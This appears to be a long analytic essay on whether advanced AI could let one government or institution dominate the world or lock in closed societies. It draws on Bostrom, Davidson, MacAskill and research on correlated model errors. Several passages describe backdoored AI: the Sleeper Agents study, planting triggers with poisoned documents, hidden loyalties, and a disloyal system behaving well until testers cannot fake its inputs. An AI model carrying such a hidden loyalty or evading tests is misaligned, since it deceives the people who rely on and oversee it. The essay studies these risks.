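A different argument for unity starts from the dangers of invention. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial and some have been mixed, but nobody has drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. It was a matter of luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

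The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, even those that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million would do so, that would be about 8,000 people.

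The remedy depends on the technology. A weapon that individuals can make at home calls for intensive surveillance, while one that gives states a strong reason to strike first calls for an authority that can restrain them. If one person could create a disease that would kill billions, both would be needed, because a single country without surveillance would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps to protect their privacy, to a failed state that harbours pirates. For a supporter of plurality, the same country might be the only place left to go if the others closed.

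Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not judge whether the benefits of stronger global control outweigh its harms. He warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because an ideology that captured it might forbid the experiments that could reveal a better way. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. According to a summary of his reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), he doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and stresses the dangers of relying too much on governance.

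Somin thinks that a few major powers can deal with global problems by agreement. When only five or six governments matter, each knows that the arrangement will collapse without it, so none can leave the work to the rest. Like Assadi, he cites the agreement to phase out CFCs. But Assadi also noted that countries find it harder to agree when an agreement could leave them open to invasion. Bostrom's best counterexample, nuclear weapons, is such a case. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the risk of annihilation at any moment, yet decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament.

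The comparison also depends on what people most want to avoid. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or more than halves the world's output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, as Europe did after the Black Death, which probably killed at least a third of Europeans. A closed singleton might last indefinitely, so people who care most about keeping the ability to correct mistakes should accept some risk of devastation to avoid one. They should be much less willing to risk extinction, which would also end that ability.

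### Whether internal division can replace outside rivals

A world authority might try to preserve the benefits of plurality within itself. Bostrom's essay on singletons suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies and regional diversity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals that would divide power more deeply. The philosopher Thomas Pogge would give world institutions the final say on some matters and states the final say on others. The political scientist Daniel Deudney rejects a world state and proposes that states bind one another through mutual restraints.

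These arrangements differ in what would happen if the centre could no longer correct itself. Societies that a singleton maintains could try out different policies, and people could move between them. But the centre of a singleton can, by definition, overcome any internal threat to its supremacy, so it could also abolish these societies. Under Pogge's or Deudney's plan, there would be no single highest agency, so the world would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

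Constitutional limits on a central government offer some protection, but their record is not encouraging. Somin observes that the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, particularly in crises. Kaufman and his colleagues found no clear sign that federations resist decline better than unitary states. The federations they studied also had foreign neighbours that people could flee to and get news from, whereas a world federation would have none.

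Much therefore depends on who controls the weapons, since no constitution can make the members and the centre each stronger than the other. Wendt allows that national armies could survive under a world state. If together they were strong enough to resist the centre, it could not easily crush them, but it might also be unable to stop one of them from building a forbidden weapon. If the centre could reliably enforce every rule, the members would depend on its restraint.

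A narrow authority may be the best compromise. Bostrom notes that his argument supports only the power to prevent the very worst disasters, not a power to make states cooperate on everything else. Inspectors who could enter any laboratory but had no say over newspapers or elections would leave most of a society's independence intact. But a body strong enough to force its way into a great power's laboratories might be strong enough to take over other functions later. Bostrom also accepts that, as far as this argument goes, one dominant superpower could prevent these disasters by imposing its will in an emergency. Such a superpower would answer at most to its own citizens.

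### Agreement and conquest

A single power could arise because states agree to it, because one state conquers the rest or because one outgrows them. Support for an agreement has been strongest after major wars. The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second, and Bostrom thinks that another catastrophe could speed up the formation of a singleton. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. The United World Federalists, founded the next year, campaigned to turn the United Nations into a federation that could control armaments. But even so soon after Hiroshima, the rival powers would not trust a common authority. The Soviet leadership dismissed such plans as attempts to impose American capitalism on the world, and the plans came to nothing.

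Jean-Jacques Rousseau had anticipated this problem in 1756, when he considered a proposal for a federation of Europe's rulers. He thought it perfectly rational, but expected that only a revolution could bring it about. He added that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent "for ages".

Conquest requires a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the whole world. The United States came closest between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs. It did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union, which then tested its own bomb. Spies had helped the Soviet effort, but according to Bostrom, it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. The American lead was short and the bombs were few, so the episode is weak evidence of how a government would behave with an overwhelming lead that it expected to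 keep.

Fear of such a lead could itself cause a war. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay in favour of spreading AI among many actors, warns that rivals might attack first if they thought one project was about to take over the world. It also lists a common opposing argument, that the United States could use its present advantage to establish Enlightenment values worldwide but may lose the chance if China catches up. If both governments think this way, the leader has a reason to hurry and the follower has a reason to attack before the lead becomes decisive.

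### Growth that keeps accelerating

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could grow until every other economy was tiny by comparison. He describes his conclusions as tentative.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size stays the same. Davidson thinks that if AI could do both mental and physical work, growth would speed up as an economy got larger, because a country could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

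He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then and k is a constant. At any moment the economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose that the leader starts with an output of 1.1 and the follower with 1, and that k is 0.03. Their economies then grow at first by 3.3 and 3 per cent a year:

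| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total | Leader's share if both grew at a constant 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 53% | 52% |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 56% | 52% |
| 28 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 70% | 52% |
| 30 | 110 | 10 | 92% | 52% |

The leader's position hardly changes for twenty years. Then its share rises from 70 to 92 per cent in two years and passes 99 per cent a little over three months later. Soon after that, the equation gives an infinite output, so it can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth.

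The follower reaches each level of output about three years after the leader. With a constant growth rate, this delay keeps the proportional gap between them the same, but when growth keeps accelerating, the economy grows by a larger percentage in each successive three years, so the gap widens.

The lead could end if growth has a limit. If neither economy could grow beyond an output of 110, the leader would reach that limit in year 30 and the follower would catch up in year 33. Davidson likewise expects other countries to catch up once the leader has exhausted what technology can do. In this example, the leader would have about three years to make its advantage permanent, perhaps by force or by seizing resources in space.

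### Trade, copying and force as limits

The two countries in the example neither trade nor copy each other's technology. Trade makes a large difference, because countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries had the same AI and traded among themselves, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow the United States.

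A country could therefore outgrow the rest only if it first produced more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that point. Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (The American share is about a quarter, so it cannot itself increase eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

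No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover the methods of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson replies that a country could separate its economy gradually or accept a temporary loss. If output were doubling every year or even every week, the loss would not last long.

He takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Research is slow and expensive, but followers can adopt others' discoveries, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Competitors can learn which methods work from public announcements, customers can train their own AI on the answers of a model they pay to use, and engineers can take a robot apart. New machines might also be built mainly outside the leading country. American AI systems might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and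 those robots would build the next generation in Germany.

To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that enrich its own companies. Davidson thinks this would require unusual unity. That unity might come from a small group that had seized power in a coup, or from a bloc of allies determined to outgrow authoritarian states. The allies might hesitate, because some of them could later use the same method against the others. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a credible promise might overcome this fear.

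Davidson also thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Suppose it then bought $1 trillion of machinery and had nine months before a competitor caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company's machinery would have to double every month to exceed that amount in time. The company would also have to keep its own government from intervening.

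Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention by other countries, which could be the strongest limit. A country with nuclear weapons can threaten retaliation however small its share of world output, as North Korea does. A government that expected to fall hopelessly behind could also act early, for instance by sabotaging the leading country's data centres. A country producing 99 per cent of the world's output would therefore have a decisive strategic advantage only if it could defend itself against such attacks or persuade others to submit without a fight.

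### The position in late 2026

Goldstein and Salib observe that no dominant institution has ever existed, and they also question whether people would consent to one. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a scenario in which most of the world's economic and military powers together create an institution with detailed goals and the power to defend itself. Goldstein and Salib reply that democratic systems include a promise to their participants that nobody will consolidate power permanently, so it is unclear why people in a plural society would agree to such an institution. Groups with different values could in theory make a bargain and have AI systems uphold it. But contracts, laws and elections already let people make commitments of varying strength and length, and few people may want a permanent one.

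This is a good argument against dominance by agreement in normal times. After a catastrophe, frightened voters might accept a commitment they would otherwise refuse. Conquest and growth do not require everyone's consent, so Goldstein and Salib have to rely on the historical record against them, and that record comes from a world without advanced AI.

At the end of 2026 no country is close to dominance. The best American models are only months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. American companies have widely adopted them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report that gives Airbnb and DoorDash as examples and warns that removing the models later would take years.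 The United States also has more than one leading developer. In November, the research group Epoch AI found that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored about the same on its capabilities index.

However, a lag of several months may now matter more than it used to. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text, and calculated that this measure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. At that pace, models improve as much in six months as they did in three and a half years before. This is not a measure of economic output, and Chinese developers may be speeding up too, but such an acceleration could turn a small lead into a large one.

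The American government is also trying to slow China down. Since 19 November it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using such chips in other countries without importing them. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Davidson thought a bloc around the United States would most likely outgrow its rivals by extending such controls.

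The American lead may be larger than it appears from public models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that their staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Withholding models for safety would also prevent competitors from training on their answers, which could widen the gap. Chinese developers may also be holding back stronger models, so the actual gap is hard to judge.

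Unreleased models can also give one government knowledge that others lack. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies announced that, while testing such models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first and are keeping their methods secret. But each company made its discovery separately, so a Chinese developer with a comparable model might make it too.

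## Government run by AI and the durability of closed societies

Many countries could stay independent and still lose the ability to correct one another. Closed societies have reopened when rulers died, soldiers refused orders, people left or threatened to leave, or neighbours set a better example or applied pressure. If AI systems took over the work of officials, police, soldiers and taxpayers, most of these influences would weaken, even if neighbouring societies were open.

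### Four reasons why governments have not lasted

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name four sources of instability that ended earlier governments and explain how each could disappear. A country could remove two of them by itself. The other two would probably disappear only if one institution dominated the world or humanity ran out of major inventions.

| Source of instability | Example | How it could disappear | Could one country achieve this alone? |
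|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government leaves no foreigners to intervene | No |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course after Stalin and Mao died | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing | Yes |
| New technology and ways of living | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | People run out of major inventions, or one group becomes too strong for any invention to unseat it | No |
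| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI systems replace the people whose support the government needs | Yes |

*AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, presumably because rivals and rebels remove most dictators before they die of old age. But if AI protected a ruler from rivals and rebels, old age would be the main limit left on his rule, and ending ageing would extend it greatly.

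Some rebellions succeed because the people a government depends on change sides or stand aside. On 9 October 1989, the security forces in Leipzig could have attacked about 70,000 demonstrators but drew back. Machines that reliably followed orders would have attacked if ordered to. Other rebellions defeat troops who stay loyal, but a government with enough AI soldiers could outnumber any rebels.

Rulers also lose power through their own errors. Treisman argues that most transitions to democracy since 1800 happened because rulers who were trying to prevent it made mistakes. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI would make such mistakes rarer, because it could take in more information and forecast further ahead. If he is right, transitions of this kind would become much less common, at least where rulers followed the AI's advice.

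### How an institution could keep its goals

A government that relies on AI systems has to keep them loyal. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution could do this for almost any goal, from reverence for a religion to a ban on certain weapons:

1. It stores the goal as a mind. A written constitution leaves new cases open, and nobody can ask its dead authors what they meant. The institution instead trains an AI system to understand the goal in detail and preserves that system for later questions. MacAskill's Forethought essay compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton in place of the US Supreme Court.
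2. It keeps exact copies in many places, compares them and replaces any that differ. If each copy had a separate 1 per cent chance of damage, a majority of three would fail about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.
3. It resets systems often. AI systems must learn to do their work, and learning might change their goals. The institution therefore returns routine workers to a tested state. For an important decision, it starts a fresh copy of the original that knows only what the decision requires.
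4. It checks systems against one another. Several fresh copies receive the same facts in different orders, and if their judgements differ, something other than the goal has influenced them. Copies that have learned little supervise those that have learned much.
5. It avoids whatever causes trouble. If an argument keeps turning loyal systems against the goal, the institution stops them from encountering it. In the extreme case, it halts philosophy and new technology altogether.

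These methods would remove a closed society's remaining ability to correct itself, because the institution would treat a convincing criticism as a fault to repair. But they could also protect elections or free speech, so their effect depends on the founders' goal.

The authors are more confident about storing a goal than about making AI systems follow it. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system reliable goals, and testing has limits because a disloyal system could behave well until it saw something its testers could not fake, such as the prime factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. The authors reply that an institution seeking stability has an easier task than today's AI developers do. It needs AI only about as capable as people, it can accept goals that are roughly right, and it can use slow and expensive methods because no competitor will overtake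 it.

### Closed countries in a divided world

Only a dominant institution can count on having no competitors. Constant resets, slow checks and a ban on new ideas would make a closed country fall behind its rivals, as Caplan expected of hermit states. Rivalry would therefore put pressure on a government run by AI, though it would favor strength and not necessarily openness.

MacAskill's Forethought essay nevertheless argues that individual countries could use these methods within their own borders. The result could last indefinitely if the country later dominated the world or could keep its share of power. Nuclear weapons may already be enough for a country to keep its share. North Korea is poor, but nobody can safely invade it, and if its rulers had loyal machines, they would no longer need to fear their own generals. Such a country could stay closed without dominating the world, so the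 fact that no institution has ever dominated it is less reassuring than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

Using AI to watch everyone would be expensive at first. *AGI and Lock-in* puts the price of computing power comparable to a human brain at about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, one AI watcher per person, working day and night, would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so after ten years the annual cost would be between $300 and $15,000. A government could also manage with far fewer watchers, since most people are no threat to it.

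AI might also enforce agreements between governments. MacAskill imagines two countries each verifying that the other's military and police systems will obey a shared treaty. Such treaties could prevent wars, but closed governments already help one another and could use them to guarantee each other's survival.

### Designed populations and power that extends itself

In one example in MacAskill's Forethought essay, Stalin uploads his mind or trains an AI system to imitate him closely. Copies of him then fill the Politburo, the army and the police. Nobody like Khrushchev would have succeeded him and released the prisoners.

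MacAskill expects that most of the beings people create will be AI systems, and that their makers will choose what these systems want. Parents may eventually be able to choose what their children want too. A dictator could then rule people designed to sincerely approve of him. He would need no secret police and could hold honest elections without risk, and few of his subjects would wish to leave or envy a neighbour's freedom. The society would formally pass Popper's test because voters could dismiss him, but they would be unable to notice a reason to do so.

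Open societies might lose the ability to correct themselves even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral views improve in the same way, parents who permanently set their children's values would stop the improvement. Adults who could edit their own minds might make themselves unable to doubt a religion or a political party.

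Goldstein and Salib question whether people can avoid unwelcome moral truths for long without suffering for it. A visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die there with no followers, but if he preaches to strangers, he may hear an argument that changes his mind. They assume that open discussion favours true ideas over merely catchy ones, and that isolation harms a society, which may not be so for a country whose machines supply everything it needs.

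A government does not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes rulers who are almost sure of staying in power for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a similar point and adds that rulers can postpone both the cost and the choice of values to preserve. Rulers may also take the first steps for an innocent reason. If AI compressed decades of wars and inventions into a few years, they would need unusual stability just to live out their natural lives safely.

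Whether these steps lead to permanent power depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. Suppose that rulers have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten years and, if they survive, 10 per cent in the next twenty, 10 per cent in the next forty, and so on. Their yearly risk roughly halves with each period, yet they have a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods (about 10,000 years) and are certain to fall eventually. If the risk for each whole period halves instead, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they have an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

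Outsiders could hardly tell these two paths apart in time, because the chance that the rulers fall within thirty years is 19 per cent on the first and about 15 per cent on the second. Much foreign influence has taken a generation to work, so it might arrive after the rulers had secured their power.

### When rulers no longer need their people

In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, the threat of exit works only if the citizen's staying is worth more to the government than the 1 unit it took from her. Suppose her staying is worth 1.5, of which her work and taxes account for 1. If machines replace both, the value falls to 0.5, and the government keeps what it took even if she threatens to leave. She can still escape if another country admits her, but threatening to leave no longer protects her or anyone else.

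In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud applies similar reasoning to the history of democracy, arguing that it came from competition between nations rather than moral enlightenment. Countries that educated their people and shared power with them became richer and stronger in war than their rivals. If AI did the work and the fighting, countries would lose that reason to treat their citizens well. AI would then be the kind of technological change that removes open societies' advantage in war.

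Duvenaud and several colleagues developed this argument in 2025 under the name *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that people can lose power without a coup. As AI replaces workers, the state comes to depend on taxes from AI profits and has little incentive to represent people who contribute nothing. AI companies use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes them wealthier still.

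*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states would lose this incentive but doubts that all people would lose power. As long as AI systems did what their owners wanted, it is hard to see how the heads of governments and leading AI companies could lose control. But this would not preserve a society's ability to correct itself, since a country run by a few people whom nobody else can influence is already closed.

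Goldstein and Salib reject the argument's comparison with *rentier states*. These are countries such as the Gulf monarchies, which own their oil, sell it abroad and need few citizens to do so. The economist Hazem Beblawi held that income from inside a country, even if substantial, is not enough to create such a state. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would depend on those citizens for part of the profits. They could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike. Norway also has great oil wealth, but its government needs votes and the help of private firms, and it remains responsive.

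They also rely on *selectorate theory*, which holds that leaders spend public money to keep the supporters they need to stay in office. With $10 billion to spend, a dictator who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $10 million. An elected leader who needs 5 million voters could give each only $2,000, so schools and roads that serve everyone are a cheaper way to win support. This calculation doesn't depend on voters having jobs. Even if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to tax it or take it over.

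This reply is persuasive for a country that is open when AI takes over the work and whose elections survive the change, but it gives much less reason for hope about a closed one. A dictator who controls the courts can nationalise the AI systems and own them as a Gulf monarch owns oil. Machines are also easier to seize than labour, because a data centre can keep running after its owner is imprisoned, while an imprisoned engineer may refuse to work. AI soldiers and police would also reduce the number of supporters a dictator needs, perhaps to the few people who control the systems. As one possible limit, Goldstein and Salib mention that AI systems with their own goals might come into conflict with leaders and demand a share of the wealth.

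AI might therefore do little to close open societies but make closed ones much less likely to reopen. That alone would defeat the safeguard in the long run. In the adapted Levins model, halving the rate of reopening made openness die out even though every other rate stayed the same.

Government run by AI might weaken people's leverage over their ruler more than their ability to find refuge abroad. A ruler who does not need his people has less reason to stop them from leaving, and he may be glad to see his critics go. But open countries might not admit them, especially if their own workers had just lost their jobs to machines.

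### The same models in many governments

Two hundred governments provide far less redundancy if they all rely on a few AI models. In 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to American federal agencies for a dollar each for a year, signed a cooperation agreement with the British government and arranged to supply Estonian secondary schools. These deals don't give a model power over a government, but if governments later let the same few models direct their police or draft their laws, a single fault could affect many governments at once.

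Someone might also build in a fault on purpose, such as a *hidden loyalty*, which would make a model serve its maker or an intruder while appearing to serve its user. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 doctored documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, not act disloyally. But developers train on much of the same internet, so one set of documents might affect several companies' models.

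Suppose that three developers supply every government, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance per century of a hidden loyalty that lets someone take over all its customers. The chance that at least one group of governments is taken over is about 14 per cent. The chance that all of them are is one in 8,000, compared with 5 per cent if a single developer supplied every government. The number of independent developers would then matter more than the number of countries.

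Experiments suggest that models from different developers are less independent than their separate origins imply. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On another set the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differed, so models may become less varied as AI improves.

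Random choice is a generous standard for comparison, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models. For each pair, they estimated from the pair's error rates and the other 36 models' answers how often the two would fail in the same way anyway. They then calculated:

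κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more shared failure than expected, and 1 means the most possible. Tieman and Markou also measured how differently the two models in each pair write by compressing their answers together, since texts with similar patterns compress well. κ averaged about 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the most different. A government that chose a model unlike its neighbour's might avoid about half of the excess shared failure, though the study cannot show that the difference in writing causes the difference in failure.

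Asking several models and taking a vote may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models both gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, but it used only 46 questions, and one of its comparisons was not statistically significant.

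Shared errors are a problem for closed governments too. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes a majority vote among AI systems to cancel random changes in their goals. Its other checks are meant for nonrandom changes, but they also rely largely on copies of the same system, which have even more in common than 15 different models do. A blind spot shared by all the copies could survive every vote and inspection, so a government that relied on these copies might fail all at once.

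If twenty governments used AI to screen asylum-seekers, they might all turn away the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar risk in hiring, with twenty employers who each ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the employers ranked at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were no doubt weaker candidates, so error does not explain the whole difference.

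The evidence on shared opinions is more mixed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests and found that answers from different models were on average 71 to 82 per cent similar in meaning. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request resemble one another anyway. In their tests, 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 80 per cent for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so the objection does not explain all of the similarity. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river. Neither team compared the models with people, whose answers may also be similar.

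*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reports how 66 models answered a political questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates had also answered. All the models fell close together on the centre-left, and their country of origin made no detectable difference. Leading models agreed with one another more (92.3 per cent) than members of the same Swiss party did (88.6 per cent).

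The agreement weakened when Barmettler asked leading models to vote in 48 real referendums. The models matched the Swiss public's result between 60 and 98 per cent of the time, though some may have learned the results in training. Two models voted no on more than four fifths of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agreed on equal rights for women and several other questions, but that the French model Mistral and the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes sided with China's government when most others criticised it. Governments that used different models might therefore share many assumptions without making the same decisions.

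### Surveillance and resistance so far

Governments already use AI to find people they distrust. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police used in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The system behind the app flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights concluded that Moscow police had used facial recognition against a man who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed protester on the metro.

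There is also evidence that such tools work. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local unrest across China with local purchases of facial recognition. Authorities bought more of it after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The contracts also made the suppliers more innovative, so repression and technical progress supported each other. This goes against the hope that a closed society must fall behind.

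Opponents of closed governments use AI as well. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, journalists who feared arrest presented their reports through two AI-generated newsreaders, so that no real person had to appear. In 2020 a Belarusian programmer abroad demonstrated software that identified masked riot police from the visible parts of their faces. Translation and automatic summaries can also help exiles reach people at home. But the Belarusian government survived, and in Venezuela an American raid, rather than the newsreaders' audience, removed Maduro. The government usually controls the networks, the cameras and the prisons, so the same software is more useful to it than to its critics.

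Goldstein and Salib think new technology could still shift power towards citizens. If ordinary people could acquire the cheap, powerful weapons described in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, rulers would have more to fear from the public. But this would be a dangerous way to keep governments responsive, because people could also use the weapons against open societies, and a frightened government might respond with even more surveillance.

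The case that AI helps small states defend themselves is stronger. Ukraine has less than a third of Russia's population, but it still held about four fifths of its territory three years after the full-scale invasion of 2022. Cheap drones were a major part of its defence, and some use AI to keep following a target after jamming cuts the operator's signal. If such weapons make territory easier to hold than to take, they help protect open countries from closed neighbours. However, Russia uses similar drones, and a closed government could defend itself with them just as well. Ukraine also depended heavily on weapons and money from other countries, so its survival is as much evidence for the value of allies as for the value of AI.

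AI may help most where people can already vote. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups in Britain discuss political questions and asked an AI system to write statements that the whole group could support. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. AI could also explain a complicated policy to voters who have no time to study it. But Barmettler found that some models' advice on the same referendum depended on the language of the question. The most consistent model gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages 98 per cent of the time. The least consistent did so only 50 per cent of the time, so it might give German-speaking and French-speaking voters opposite advice.

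## Space settlement and the advantage of arriving first

Governments on Earth share markets, suppliers and AI models, so a fault in one place can reach many of them. Some writers hope that settlers in space would escape these ties. The online magazine *The Space Review* expects libertarians to welcome the chance to leave coercive governments behind, and other liberals to welcome a choice of planets. In *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth*, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell (2015) writes that settlers could escape "external tyranny", or oppression by outsiders such as invading armies, because the distances would overwhelm any police force or army.

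### What distance does to government

A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions, and about 4.2 years to reach the nearest star. Cockell compares such delays to life before the telegraph, but the comparison overstates the isolation of Mars. An official on Earth could send an order there and learn within 45 minutes whether anyone had obeyed it. In 1800 a letter from London to Calcutta took about half a year, yet the East India Company ruled much of India.

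Travel is a stronger barrier. With present rockets, the journey to Mars takes six months or more, and the planets line up well for it only about every 26 months, so soldiers could not arrive quickly to enforce the order. Even government by message would fail at the nearest star, because a question and its answer would take eight and a half years. A president with a four-year term would leave office before receiving a reply to an ultimatum.

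Fugitives would also be hard to catch. Suppose that a ship leaves at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and a pursuer follows five years later at 95 per cent. The fugitives are then 4.5 light years ahead, and the pursuer gains on them by 0.05 light years per year, so the chase lasts 90 years. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider this kind of escape one of the two most likely strategies for competing groups, along with a mass expansion to claim as many resources as possible. A tyrant who foresaw such an escape might choose mass expansion to leave fugitives nowhere to go.

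*Engineering territory*, a study of Silicon Valley's plans for leaving existing states, is more skeptical of hopes for space settlement. It argues that picturing space as an empty frontier relies on the same reasoning colonists used to justify taking land on Earth, and it compares the planned settlements with colonial-era corporations. Space has no known inhabitants to dispossess, but the comparison raises the question of how such a corporation would treat its own settlers.

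### Settlements with one supplier of air

On Mars, unlike on Earth, someone has to make the air people breathe. Someone also has to melt the water and grow the food, and whoever controls these supplies can threaten to withhold them from dissenters. Cockell's *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008) predicts that the apparently free expanses of space will nurture "some of the most appalling tyrannies that human society can contrive".

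Rulers could also pass off oppressive rules as safety rules, because many strict rules in a settlement would be necessary for survival and settlers would find it hard to tell the difference. Protest would be unusually risky, because a riot that broke a pressure wall could kill everyone. In *Dissent, Revolution and Liberty Beyond Earth*, Cockell (2016) therefore expects settlers to become conservative and the authorities to suppress dissent out of caution. Even exile, which many governments on Earth have used as a mild punishment, would kill anyone who had no other settlement to go to.

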